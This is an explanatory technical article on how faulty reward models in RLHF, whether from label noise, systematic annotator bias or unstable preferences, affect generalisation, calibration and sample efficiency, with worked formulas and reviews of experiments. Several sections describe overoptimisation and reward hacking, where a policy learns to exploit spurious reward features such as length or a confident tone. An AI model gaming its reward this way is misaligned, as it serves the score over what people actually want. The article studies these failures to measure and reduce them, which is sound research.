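# How Reward-Model Faults in RLHF Affect Generalisation, Calibration and Sample Efficiency

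## How preference training works and what the three outcomes mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it where nobody can write a rule for a good answer but people can tell which of two answers they prefer. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any response a numerical score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Researchers call the language model in this last stage the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

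The reward model approximates human judgement, and it makes mistakes. Annotators mislabel pairs, share biases or have no settled view to report, and the reward model must extrapolate from the pairs they labelled to text that nobody has rated. These faults could worsen the finished policy's performance on unfamiliar inputs (generalisation), weaken the match between its confidence and its accuracy (calibration), or increase the amount of data needed to train it (sample efficiency).

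Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that follows the initial pass over web text into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last of these, an automatic checker called a verifier, such as an answer key or a unit test, supplies the reward. Experiments with verifiers offer useful evidence about wrong rewards, but their findings should be applied to RLHF with care because a verifier usually marks an answer right or wrong, while a reward model gives a graded score to any text.

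### One prompt through the pipeline

A model fresh from its initial training predicts how a text continues, so it may not answer a prompt such as "How long does sunlight take to reach the Earth?" In Lambert's example, the prompt is an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base filled in the name and ran on into unrelated web text, whereas Tülu 3 405B, which had full post-training, replied in two sentences. Supervised fine-tuning begins this change by training the model to predict, token by token, the good responses in a set of examples. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, on which most later recipes are based, used about 10,000 examples for this step, then 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

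The fine-tuned model is the starting policy, written π₀. Developers sample two responses from it. Response A reads "About eight minutes and twenty seconds." Response B is a confidently worded paragraph that gives the figure as exactly eight minutes. An annotator picks one.

The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, links these numbers to choices:

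P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all labelled pairs. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, it predicts that annotators choose A 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, in which case the update pushes the scores towards each other. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

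Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely. The common algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the average:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains another network to predict the reward to come at each token. It also clips the update, so that one batch cannot push a response's probability far beyond its previous value.
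- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to one prompt and compares each with the mean score of the others.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also compares responses within a group, but divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. A group whose scores differ by hundredths can therefore produce updates as large as one whose scores differ by whole points, and small errors in the reward model can grow with them.

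### What the policy is aiming at

Unchecked pursuit of the score would soon carry the policy into text unlike anything the annotators saw. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the starting point:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response that the policy π produces, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from its starting distribution. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement.

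This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own responses, so both terms fit under one average. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β, which is the logarithm of π divided by π₀ · exp(r/β). Let Z(x) be the sum of π₀ · exp(r/β) over all responses. Dividing by Z(x) makes that product a proper probability distribution, and the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between the policy and this distribution, minus log Z(x), which no choice of policy can alter. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore

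π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

A response's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / β). Suppose the only two possible responses, A and B, start at 80% and 20%, and the reward model scores B one point higher. B then rises to 65% if β is 0.5, and to 93% if β is 0.25. Overscoring a response by d multiplies its odds by exp(d / β), so when β is low, a modest scoring error changes behaviour a lot.

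Real training only approximates this solution because it stops after a limited number of steps and works from samples. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models also switch off the KL penalty, in which case the formula does not apply.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and best-of-n sampling share components with RLHF. DPO skips the separate reward model. It treats β · log(π/π₀) as the reward and fits the policy directly to the annotators' choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses at inference time and returns the one with the highest reward-model score.

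Preference training does not guarantee better answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reward model's score from a ground-truth reward that reflects what people want. Experimenters need some version of this ground-truth reward, called the gold reward, and often use a second reward model instead of human judgement to provide it. Overoptimisation occurs when further training still raises the reward model's score but the gold reward stalls or falls.

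### Noise, systematic error and preferences that were never there

Wrong labels arise in different ways and have different consequences. Random label noise flips labels with a probability that does not depend on the responses' content. Researchers usually simulate it by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a fixed share of randomly selected pairs, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) does.

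Such noise is comparatively mild because it shrinks the gap between two responses' scores but preserves their order, as long as fewer than half the labels flip. Suppose annotators would prefer response A to response B 80% of the time and a quarter of the labels flip. A then wins 65% of the time in the data. A reward model that fits these data perfectly still ranks A first, but the gap between the scores falls from 1.39 to 0.62. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similarly gentle decline in practice, on ratings with more than two levels. Reward-model accuracy (the share of response pairs ranked correctly) on RewardBench, a standard test, was 80% with a quarter of the training labels random, 76% with half random, and 53%, close to chance, with all of them random. Noise levels from different experiments aren't always comparable, however, because swapping half of all two-way labels destroys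 the information in them, while replacing half with coin flips changes only about a quarter.

Random label noise does more harm when data is limited, because a large reward model can memorise individual wrong labels. Flips that were random across the dataset then become particular mistakes about particular kinds of text. Real disagreement is also seldom uniform. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in one popular human-labelled dataset are noisy, and stresses that noise concentrates on complex and ambiguous prompts.

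Systematic error is error tied to a property of the response, such as length or a confident tone. If hurried annotators tend to pick the longer answer, response B gains an advantage that has nothing to do with sunlight. Collecting more labels from the same people only makes the estimate of the wrong score more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the annotators' condition while labelling shifts a preference from 50% to 53%. That shift adds 0.12 to the fitted difference in reward, which more than triples the favoured response's odds at the exact optimum with β at 0.1.

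Whether the policy can exploit a reward error matters as much as the error's size. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a faulty reward as a true part plus a spurious feature that happened to accompany good answers in the preference data. Optimisation pushes the policy towards responses with more of that feature. If the feature is less closely linked to quality in deployment, the rate of acceptable answers can fall even though the reward looked predictive in training. An error is exploitable, as this one is, when it gives undeserved reward and the policy can learn to trigger it. Other systematic errors may have little effect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews work on verifiers in which faulty tests for programming problems inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on held-out problems. Over 800 steps, the policy did not learn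 to collect more of the undeserved reward.

Both kinds of error assume that the annotator has a true preference, which the label misreports. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often have no such preference on questions of value. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people asked the same political question months apart may give nearly unrelated answers. Some have no opinion and answer to be cooperative, while others form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Annotators who rate harmfulness or political neutrality are in a similar position, though their choices between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer are usually reliable. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the verdicts depend on which annotators are included,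 but not that the remaining annotators were right.

Unstable preferences need a different remedy from noise. Averaging more labels can recover an existing preference, but if there is none, it only makes the average more stable. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating items after some time, rewording them and changing the order of the responses, then counting a judgement as a preference only if it stays the same. They concede that these checks miss consistent differences in interpretation. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and one who always reads it as "emotionally supportive" would both pass, even though they disagree.

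### Defining the outcomes so that they can be measured

Generalisation is performance on prompts or tasks unlike those used in training. An experimenter has to say how they differ, because a new topic, a new language and a new kind of task are different tests. The score should come from the gold reward or from known correct answers, because these prompts or tasks are also unlike the reward model's training data. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, described how reward models that learn from limited feedback assign wrong values to inputs outside their training data.

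The scores themselves are also worth reporting, not just the drop between familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A policy that scores 80% on familiar prompts and 60% on unfamiliar ones has a larger drop than one that scores 65% and 58%, but it does better on both.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Confidence can mean the probability that the policy assigns to the tokens of its answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. It can also mean verbalised confidence, which is the figure or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is. RLHF may affect the two in different ways. The optimum above changes token probabilities directly, whereas verbalised confidence is part of the response, so annotators who like an assured tone can reward it whether or not the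 answer is right.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A hundred answers in three bins might look like this:

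| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.13. The gap between average confidence (0.81) and accuracy (0.70) over all hundred answers is smaller, at 0.11, because slight underconfidence in the lowest bin offsets part of the overconfidence in other bins. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every question has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. ECE also depends on where the experimenter draws the bins, so comparing two policies requires using the same bins for both.

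Sample efficiency has three senses, and results in one say little about the others.

The first concerns how many preference labels it takes to reach a given reward-model accuracy or policy quality. Label noise raises this number. A flip rate of one quarter halves the signal in each label, so settling a close comparison takes roughly four times as many labels. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists methods that need fewer labels, such as asking annotators only about the pairs whose labels would be most informative.

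Sample efficiency can also be measured in reinforcement-learning steps. Razin and colleagues measure how long the policy takes to raise the gold reward by a fixed amount. They prove that this can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if the model gives similar scores to the policy's likely responses.

The third outcome, sample efficiency, is how few examples the policy needs to learn a new task after RLHF ends. An experimenter can measure it by fine-tuning the policy on the task and counting the examples it needs to reach, say, 80% accuracy. The experimenter should also report the starting accuracy, since a policy that starts at 60% may need fewer examples than one that starts at 50% without learning any faster.

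### Separating the effect of training from the effect of a faulty reward

Many studies compare a model before and after RLHF. Lambert, for example, reports that RLHF generalises far better across domains than supervised fine-tuning. This finding compares training methods and does not show how a better or worse reward model would have changed the result.

Preference training can make a policy overconfident even when the reward model has no faults. For example, on some class of questions, the starting policy might give its favoured answer a probability of 70% and be right 70% of the time, so that it is perfectly calibrated. A faultless reward model might then score each answer by its true chance of being right, which is 0.7 for the favoured answer and 0.3 for the alternative. With β at 0.2, the optimal policy would give the favoured answer a probability of 95%, although that answer would still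 be right only 70% of the time, a gap of 25 percentage points.

To isolate the effect of a fault, two training runs must differ only in the reward, with the same starting policy, prompts, algorithm, β and number of steps. If ECE is 0.05 before training, 0.20 after training on the clean reward and 0.23 after training on the corrupted one, preference training accounts for 0.15 of the increase and the fault for 0.03.

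Even this design can mislead, because faults also change how far the policy moves. In the example above, flipping a quarter of the preference labels would shrink the reward difference from 0.4 to about 0.2, and the favoured answer would end at 86% instead of 95%. The policy trained with the worse reward model would look better calibrated simply because it had stayed closer to its starting point. Experimenters can check for this by reporting each run's KL divergence. Razin and colleagues describe rescaling all reward models' scores to a common spread as common practice. Rescaling removes the shrinkage, but it also enlarges any errors the noisy reward model has learned.

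## Measuring faults in preference labels and in the reward model

Developers can look for faults in the labels and in the reward model before training a policy. They first need to decide what would make a label wrong, which depends on the job they gave the annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three such jobs. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may represent the public, with some authority to settle how the system should behave. If the job is to extend the designers' judgement, a label that contradicts the designers' answer key is a mistake. If the annotators represent the public, the key doesn't determine which labels are wrong, and disagreement among annotators may accurately reflect a divided population.

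### Repeat labels and annotator agreement

The most common check gives the same pair of responses to several annotators and counts how often they agree. Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs, so researchers usually correct for chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two annotators:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement on 68% of pairs, where chance alone would produce 50%, gives a kappa of 0.36.

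That 68% agreement can come from careless annotators or from careful ones who disagree. Suppose every pair has a clearly better response, but each annotator mislabels 20% of pairs at random. Two annotators agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2), which adds up to 68%. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but every pair divides the population 80 to 20. Two randomly chosen annotators still agree 68% of the time. Hiring more annotators can't distinguish these cases, because the labels split 80 to 20 in both.

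Showing annotators the same pair again can distinguish careful people with settled views from error-prone annotators. The careful people would repeat their answers, whereas the error-prone annotators would match their own earlier labels only 68% of the time. Coyne therefore accepts agreement between annotators as a check when they should converge on a fact or on the designers' view, but considers it inappropriate when they represent a varied population.

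### Screening annotators

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who reads some pairs carefully and labels the rest by coin toss. A coin toss gives the same label as careful reading half the time, so the random flip rate is half the share of pairs labelled by coin toss. An annotator who reads 80% of pairs carefully has a flip rate of 10%.

An expert who relabels a sample of the annotator's work will struggle to detect occasional carelessness on pairs where careful readers often disagree. If 70% of careful readers would prefer response A, two careful readers agree on that pair only 58% of the time. An annotator who is careful 80% of the time and guesses at random otherwise agrees with the expert 56% of the time, and that drop is hard to distinguish from sampling error. If 95% of careful readers would prefer A, the same carelessness lowers agreement from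 90.5% to 82.4%, which is easier to detect.

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to distinguish a fully careful annotator from a less careful one, even with the best possible statistical test. Three of their four datasets required roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator. The fourth, Skywork, required far fewer because most of its preferences are clear. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly audit on this scale would require an expert to recheck 10–50% of them. Liu, Wang and colleagues consider this infeasible and point out that a company that could afford it could hire the experts to annotate instead.

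They propose hiding duplicates in the annotator's own queue instead, so that disagreement between people no longer matters. If a careful annotator repeats an answer 95% of the time, one who is careful on 80% of pairs and guesses on the rest repeats it 86% of the time (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%). Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15–20 repeats per annotator. On a job of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Twenty repeats are enough to detect someone who guesses throughout, but the standard error is about eight percentage points, too large to tell 86% from 95%. A hundred repeats reduce it to about 3.5 points.

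Repeating a comparison to check an annotator's consistency can also mislead. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand response will look perfectly consistent unless the second showing reverses the order, and one who always picks the longer response will look consistent even then. A careful annotator who finds two responses almost equally good may choose differently the second time.

Golden questions are items with known answers that developers mix into annotators' ordinary work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model how annotators respond to pay and monitoring. They conclude that golden questions should have near-certain answers and look like the other items. In an experiment with paid participants, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than instructed manipulation checks, which are survey items that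 tell people which option to choose. However, because their answers are so clear, golden questions measure effort only on easy pairs, and an annotator can pass them all while still guessing on hard ones.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Repeat tests can also identify labels that don't reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues applied them to PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if the same annotator's scores for similar items differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms, so the problem is not limited to a few bad annotators. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers have little basis for screening people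 in advance.

The overall inconsistency rate depends heavily on which items count as similar. The main PRISM analysis found that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold but a much wider pool found that 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were. The wider pool may include different responses to similar prompts, which an annotator could rightly score differently.

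Exact repeats avoid that difficulty. In 44 cases, a PRISM annotator gave clearly different scores to an identical prompt and response. One scored an exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning answers with no underlying preference, because the content offered little to have a view about. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. An annotator who gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. These classifications rest on the researchers' judgement, and because they cover only inconsistent cases, they don't show what share of all labels lacks a preference.

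PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

To see whether such instability affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. Annotators with below-median ratios, the more stable half, rated content 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest. The unstable annotators were therefore systematically more permissive, rather than just noisier around the same average. Filtering based on this ratio changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

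Some of this pattern could come from the measure itself. Someone who rates every prompt in a theme near 100 has little room to vary, so strict raters may look consistent partly because the scale stops at 100. Prompts within a theme also differ in severity, and an annotator who notices the differences will give more varied ratings. In simulated panels of five, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the majority label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The paper gives no total for these counts, so they can't be checked against the 18.6%. Dropping a random half of the annotators would be a useful control, because changing the pool can alone change the result of close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

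### Automatic flagging

Software can search for suspect labels without asking anyone again. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* used Cleanlab, an open-source library that compares each label with a classifier's prediction and flags those that the classifier confidently contradicts. Its noise estimates for five public datasets are simply the shares that Cleanlab flagged:

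| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The 38.97% figure for HH-RLHF is a percentage of single responses, because the paper defines a sample as one prompt with one response. It doesn't mean that 38.97% of the dataset's preference pairs are wrong. A mediocre response may carry a positive label because it beat a worse one, but a classifier given only the mediocre response could reasonably predict a negative label.

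Real disagreement between people also causes labels to be flagged. If careful readers split 70 to 30 on every pair, even a perfect predictor of the majority view will contradict 30% of the labels, although each label accurately records somebody's preference. Liu, Wang and colleagues state, based on earlier work, that noise exceeds 20% in many preference datasets, but some of that noise may also be real disagreement.

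Bad labels can also produce a low rate. If annotators consistently favour long responses, the classifier learns to predict that long responses win and does not flag those labels. The form of the labels may also explain part of the contrast in the table, since the three datasets with low rates contain graded ratings of single responses.

Developers can estimate the error rate from the flags by relabelling random samples of both flagged and unflagged items. Suppose careful reviewers find that 30% of the flagged items and 5% of the unflagged ones are wrong. If 39% of items are flagged, the overall error rate is 0.39 × 30% + 0.61 × 5%, or about 15%. Without the sample of unflagged items, the estimate would miss every error that the classifier shares with the annotators.

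### What random flips do to the fitted rewards

With an estimate of the flip rate, developers can work out what random noise should do to the reward model. Let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers response A to response B, and let e be the probability that something then flips the label. A label favours A if the annotator prefers A and no flip occurs, or if the annotator prefers B and a flip does occur. The observed preference is therefore

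q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). Flips move every preference towards an even split, but the preferred response is still more likely to be labelled as better as long as e is below one half.

The Bradley-Terry model converts the probability p that one response is preferred to another into a reward gap of log(p / (1 − p)). If p is 0.9, the gap is 2.20. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the observed preference falls to 0.74 and the fitted gap to 1.05. The fitted gap at this flip rate can't exceed log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, however strong the true preference is.

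Flips also make each label less informative. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which for a single label is 1 / (p(1 − p)) without flips and (1 − 2e)² / (q(1 − q)) with them. When preferences are nearly even, p and q are both close to one half, and the information falls by a factor of (1 − 2e)². At a flip rate of 0.2 that factor is 0.36, so annotators must supply about 2.8 times as many labels for the same precision. The multiple is larger for clearer preferences:

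| True preference | Observed preference | True gap | Fitted gap | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 2.9 times |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 5.9 times |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 46 times |

The last row is less of a concern if the aim is only to find the better response, because the comparison is so one-sided that a few labels are enough to identify that response, even with the flips.

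### Where the derivation fails

The derivation assumes enough data to estimate each preference. Real datasets often have only one label per pair, which a large reward model can memorise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* shows that the expected training loss on an item is a weighted sum of the loss against the true label and the loss against wrong labels, where the weight on the wrong labels is the probability that the item is mislabelled. Training reduces the whole sum, so it pushes the model to fit wrong labels as well as true ones. If the model memorises a flipped label, it reverses the order of that pair instead of shrinking the gap between the two rewards.

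Even with unlimited data, the fitted order is sure to be correct only for responses that annotators compare directly. Flipped labels shrink the gaps between scores by different proportions, so adding the fitted gaps across several comparisons can give the wrong order. For example, four responses might have true scores of 0, 2.2, 4.4 and 6, with a flip rate of 0.2. If annotators compare the first with the second, the second with the third, and the first with the fourth, the fitted scores are 0, 1.05, 2.09 and 1.38. The fourth response is the best but ranks below the third. Comparing these two directly would provide evidence against this ranking.

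Systematic bias breaks the derivation in another way. It adds to one response's score instead of pulling the preference towards an even split, so it can reverse the preference between two responses with similar scores.

The flip rate may also vary from item to item. Liu, Cai and colleagues describe one relatively harmless form, in which low effort multiplies every true reward gap by the same fraction. If the fraction is one half, a 99% preference becomes 91% and a 60% preference becomes 55%, which is equivalent to flipping about 8% of labels on the clear pair and 25% on the close one. Because all gaps shrink in proportion, they remain additive and the ranking does not change.

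Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) study a more damaging form of label flipping in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They replace the single rate e with a rate that depends on the pair's length, its perplexity (how improbable the text is to a language model) and the difference in reward between its two responses. If the rate for some kind of pair exceeds one half, most labels of that kind are wrong, and training on more of them reinforces the reversed order. This can happen even when the average flip rate looks moderate.

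Their experiment imposed an extreme version, in which a randomly initialised noise model scored each training pair on these features and the researchers flipped the label of every pair whose score passed a threshold. They tuned the noise model so that a chosen share of labels would be flipped. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, with DPO and tested its implicit reward on clean pairs. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell from 68.2% without added flips to 51.9% with 40% of labels flipped. On HH_Golden, where chosen and rejected responses differ more clearly, it fell from 98.9% to 58.6%.

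If the model had learned the correct order on untouched kinds of pair and the reversed order on the others, it would score about 60%, which is close to the HH_Golden result. By contrast, *Beyond Binary Preferences* reported a gentle decline under random labels, although the two experiments used different data and models. A direct comparison would need another run with the same share of labels flipped at random.

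### What held-out accuracy shows and misses

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, which are labelled pairs kept out of its training data. A large drop from training accuracy to held-out accuracy suggests that the model has memorised individual labels. Held-out accuracy near 50% means that the model has learned little that helps it rank new pairs from the same source.

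The score also reflects errors in the test labels. If the reward model ranks a fraction a of pairs correctly and a fraction e of the test labels are flipped at random, the measured accuracy is e + (1 − 2e)a. With a flip rate of 0.2, a measured accuracy of 70% implies a true accuracy of 83%, and a flawless reward model would score only 80%. Scores for two reward models are therefore comparable only when measured on the same test labels. This calculation assumes that the flips are unrelated to the reward model's mistakes.

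When the training and test labels share a systematic error, the measured score can rise as the reward model gets worse. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the drop in accuracy was visible because the researchers left the test labels clean. If they had reversed the same kinds of pair in the test set, a model that had learned the reversals could have scored close to 99%. Developers need some test labels from a more careful source, and they should report accuracy separately by topic, length difference and strength of preference. They can also edit one property of a response, such as by adding padding, and check whether the reward changes.

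Accuracy measures only whether the reward model scores the preferred response higher. If 90% of careful annotators prefer one response, a reward model that scores it 1.05 higher than the other is as accurate on that pair as one that scores it 2.20 higher, so held-out accuracy can miss the shrinkage in score gaps that random label flips cause. To detect this shrinkage, developers can group pairs by the preference the reward model predicts and compare each prediction with the share of careful annotators who chose that response. The reward model with the 1.05 gap will predict 74% on pairs where the annotators' share is 90%.

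Held-out pairs also come from responses collected before reinforcement learning began, and the policy may later write quite different text, so accuracy on those pairs is an uncertain guide to the finished policy. In the UltraFeedback runs, accuracy fell almost to chance, but the trained model's win rate against its starting point was 67% without added flips and 64% with 40% of labels flipped.

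## Comparing policies trained on better and worse reward models

Xu and colleagues found that heavy label flipping lowered win rate only slightly. This could mean that policies tolerate bad labels, or that the comparison was too weak to detect the harm. To find out which, an experimenter has to change only the labels and judge the policies by a standard unaffected by the corruption.

### The controlled experiment

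The usual design has six steps:

1. Choose a gold reward, usually a large reward model trained on human comparisons.
2. Sample pairs of responses, label them with the gold reward, and copy the labels several times. Leave one copy clean and corrupt each of the others by a known amount.
3. Fit one reward model to each copy, with the same initial weights and training settings.
4. Train one policy against each reward model, changing nothing else. Save checkpoints along the way.
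5. Score each checkpoint's responses to held-out prompts with the gold reward, measure its KL divergence from the starting policy, and compare the policies at equal KL.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with several random seeds, because one unlucky reward model can look like an effect of noise.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) used a fixed reward model to supply the labels because human judgements cost too much. Estimating a win rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons, so evaluating ten checkpoints at each of six noise levels would take about 144,000, not counting repeats with new seeds.

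### Why policies have to be compared at equal KL

Because of overoptimisation, the gold reward usually rises and then falls as a policy moves away from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that simple curves predict this pattern well. For reinforcement learning, with d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward is

R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b · d. Suppose a clean reward model has a = 1 and b = 0.4, while a noisy one has a = 0.8 and the same b:

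| KL divergence | Gold gain, clean reward model | Gold gain, noisy reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| 7.4 | 1.63 | 1.09 (peak) |
| 20 | 1.79 (peak) | 0.90 |
| 55 | 1.48 | 0.00 |

The clean reward model does better in every row. But if the clean run stopped at a KL of 1 and the noisy run continued to 7.4, the noisy run would appear better, at 1.09 to 1.00. The gap caused by the noise also grows from 0.20 to 1.48 down the table, so a single figure for it is hard to interpret without the corresponding KL.

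Experimenters should also report results after both runs have completed the same training recipe. A reward-model fault may move the policy further from its starting point, and this would affect a developer who uses that recipe. The equal-KL comparison shows whether the reward moves the policy in a worse direction, while the fixed-recipe comparison also includes the effect of how far the policy moved.

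Policies can be matched on KL without a carefully tuned KL penalty. In their online summary of the paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton report that penalising KL did not change the policy's gold reward at a given KL, so saved checkpoints should do as well, at least in settings like theirs. They also warn against using KL to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimisation. One of them explained in an online discussion of the paper that they chose KL mostly because earlier work had used it.

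The curve cannot yet replace the experiment. Its constants change smoothly with the size of the reward model, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original work found no explicit law for the number of preference labels. The curve also has no term for the noise rate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the curve, so the logarithm in the formula may have no deeper significance.

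### Ten reward models that take turns as the gold standard

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used this kind of design to test whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. They flipped different shares of the labels in a set of about 112,000 preference pairs and trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They nested the flips, so label sets with flip rates of 10% and 15% would differ on only 5% of pairs. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations of a gold reward and an imperfect substitute.

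The same Llama model served as the starting policy. Wen and colleagues optimised it against each reward model with PPO, without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling from 1,280 candidates. They measured the result with the normalised drop ratio:

ratio = (gold score of the policy trained on the substitute − gold score of the starting policy) / (gold score of the policy trained on the gold reward − gold score of the starting policy)

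If a policy starts with a score of 2 and reaches 6 when trained on the gold reward but 5 when trained on the substitute, the ratio is 3/4, because the substitute produced three quarters of the gain from the gold reward. A ratio of 1 means no loss, 0 means no improvement over the starting policy, and a negative value means that training on the substitute made the policy worse.

A higher ratio therefore means a smaller loss, but the paper's wording obscures this. Wen and colleagues call the measure a drop ratio, treat it as an estimate of "policy regret", and in one sentence swap the definitions of the two trained policies. They found that policies trained on more accurate reward models kept more of the possible gain, but they describe accuracy as "positively related to policy regret", which sounds as if better reward models did more damage.

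The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Kendall's rank correlation, which is easier to interpret because it counts pairs, was 0.66 and 0.47, so the more accurate of two reward models gave the better result roughly 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO. The most accurate reward model did not always produce the best policy. The average of 1/rank for its policy was 0.63 with best-of-n and 0.52 with PPO, on a scale where always coming first scores 1 and always coming second scores 0.5.

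The 90 combinations reuse the same ten reward models and ten policies, so these correlations are less certain than they would be if the combinations were independent. Wen and colleagues also ran a test that varied the KL penalty with the same reward models. At zero penalty, the correlation was only 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment, also at zero penalty. In the new test, it rose to 0.67 at a penalty of 0.05, and they suggest that a moderate penalty makes PPO more predictable. But the two results at zero penalty differ by 0.13, so much of that rise could be chance.

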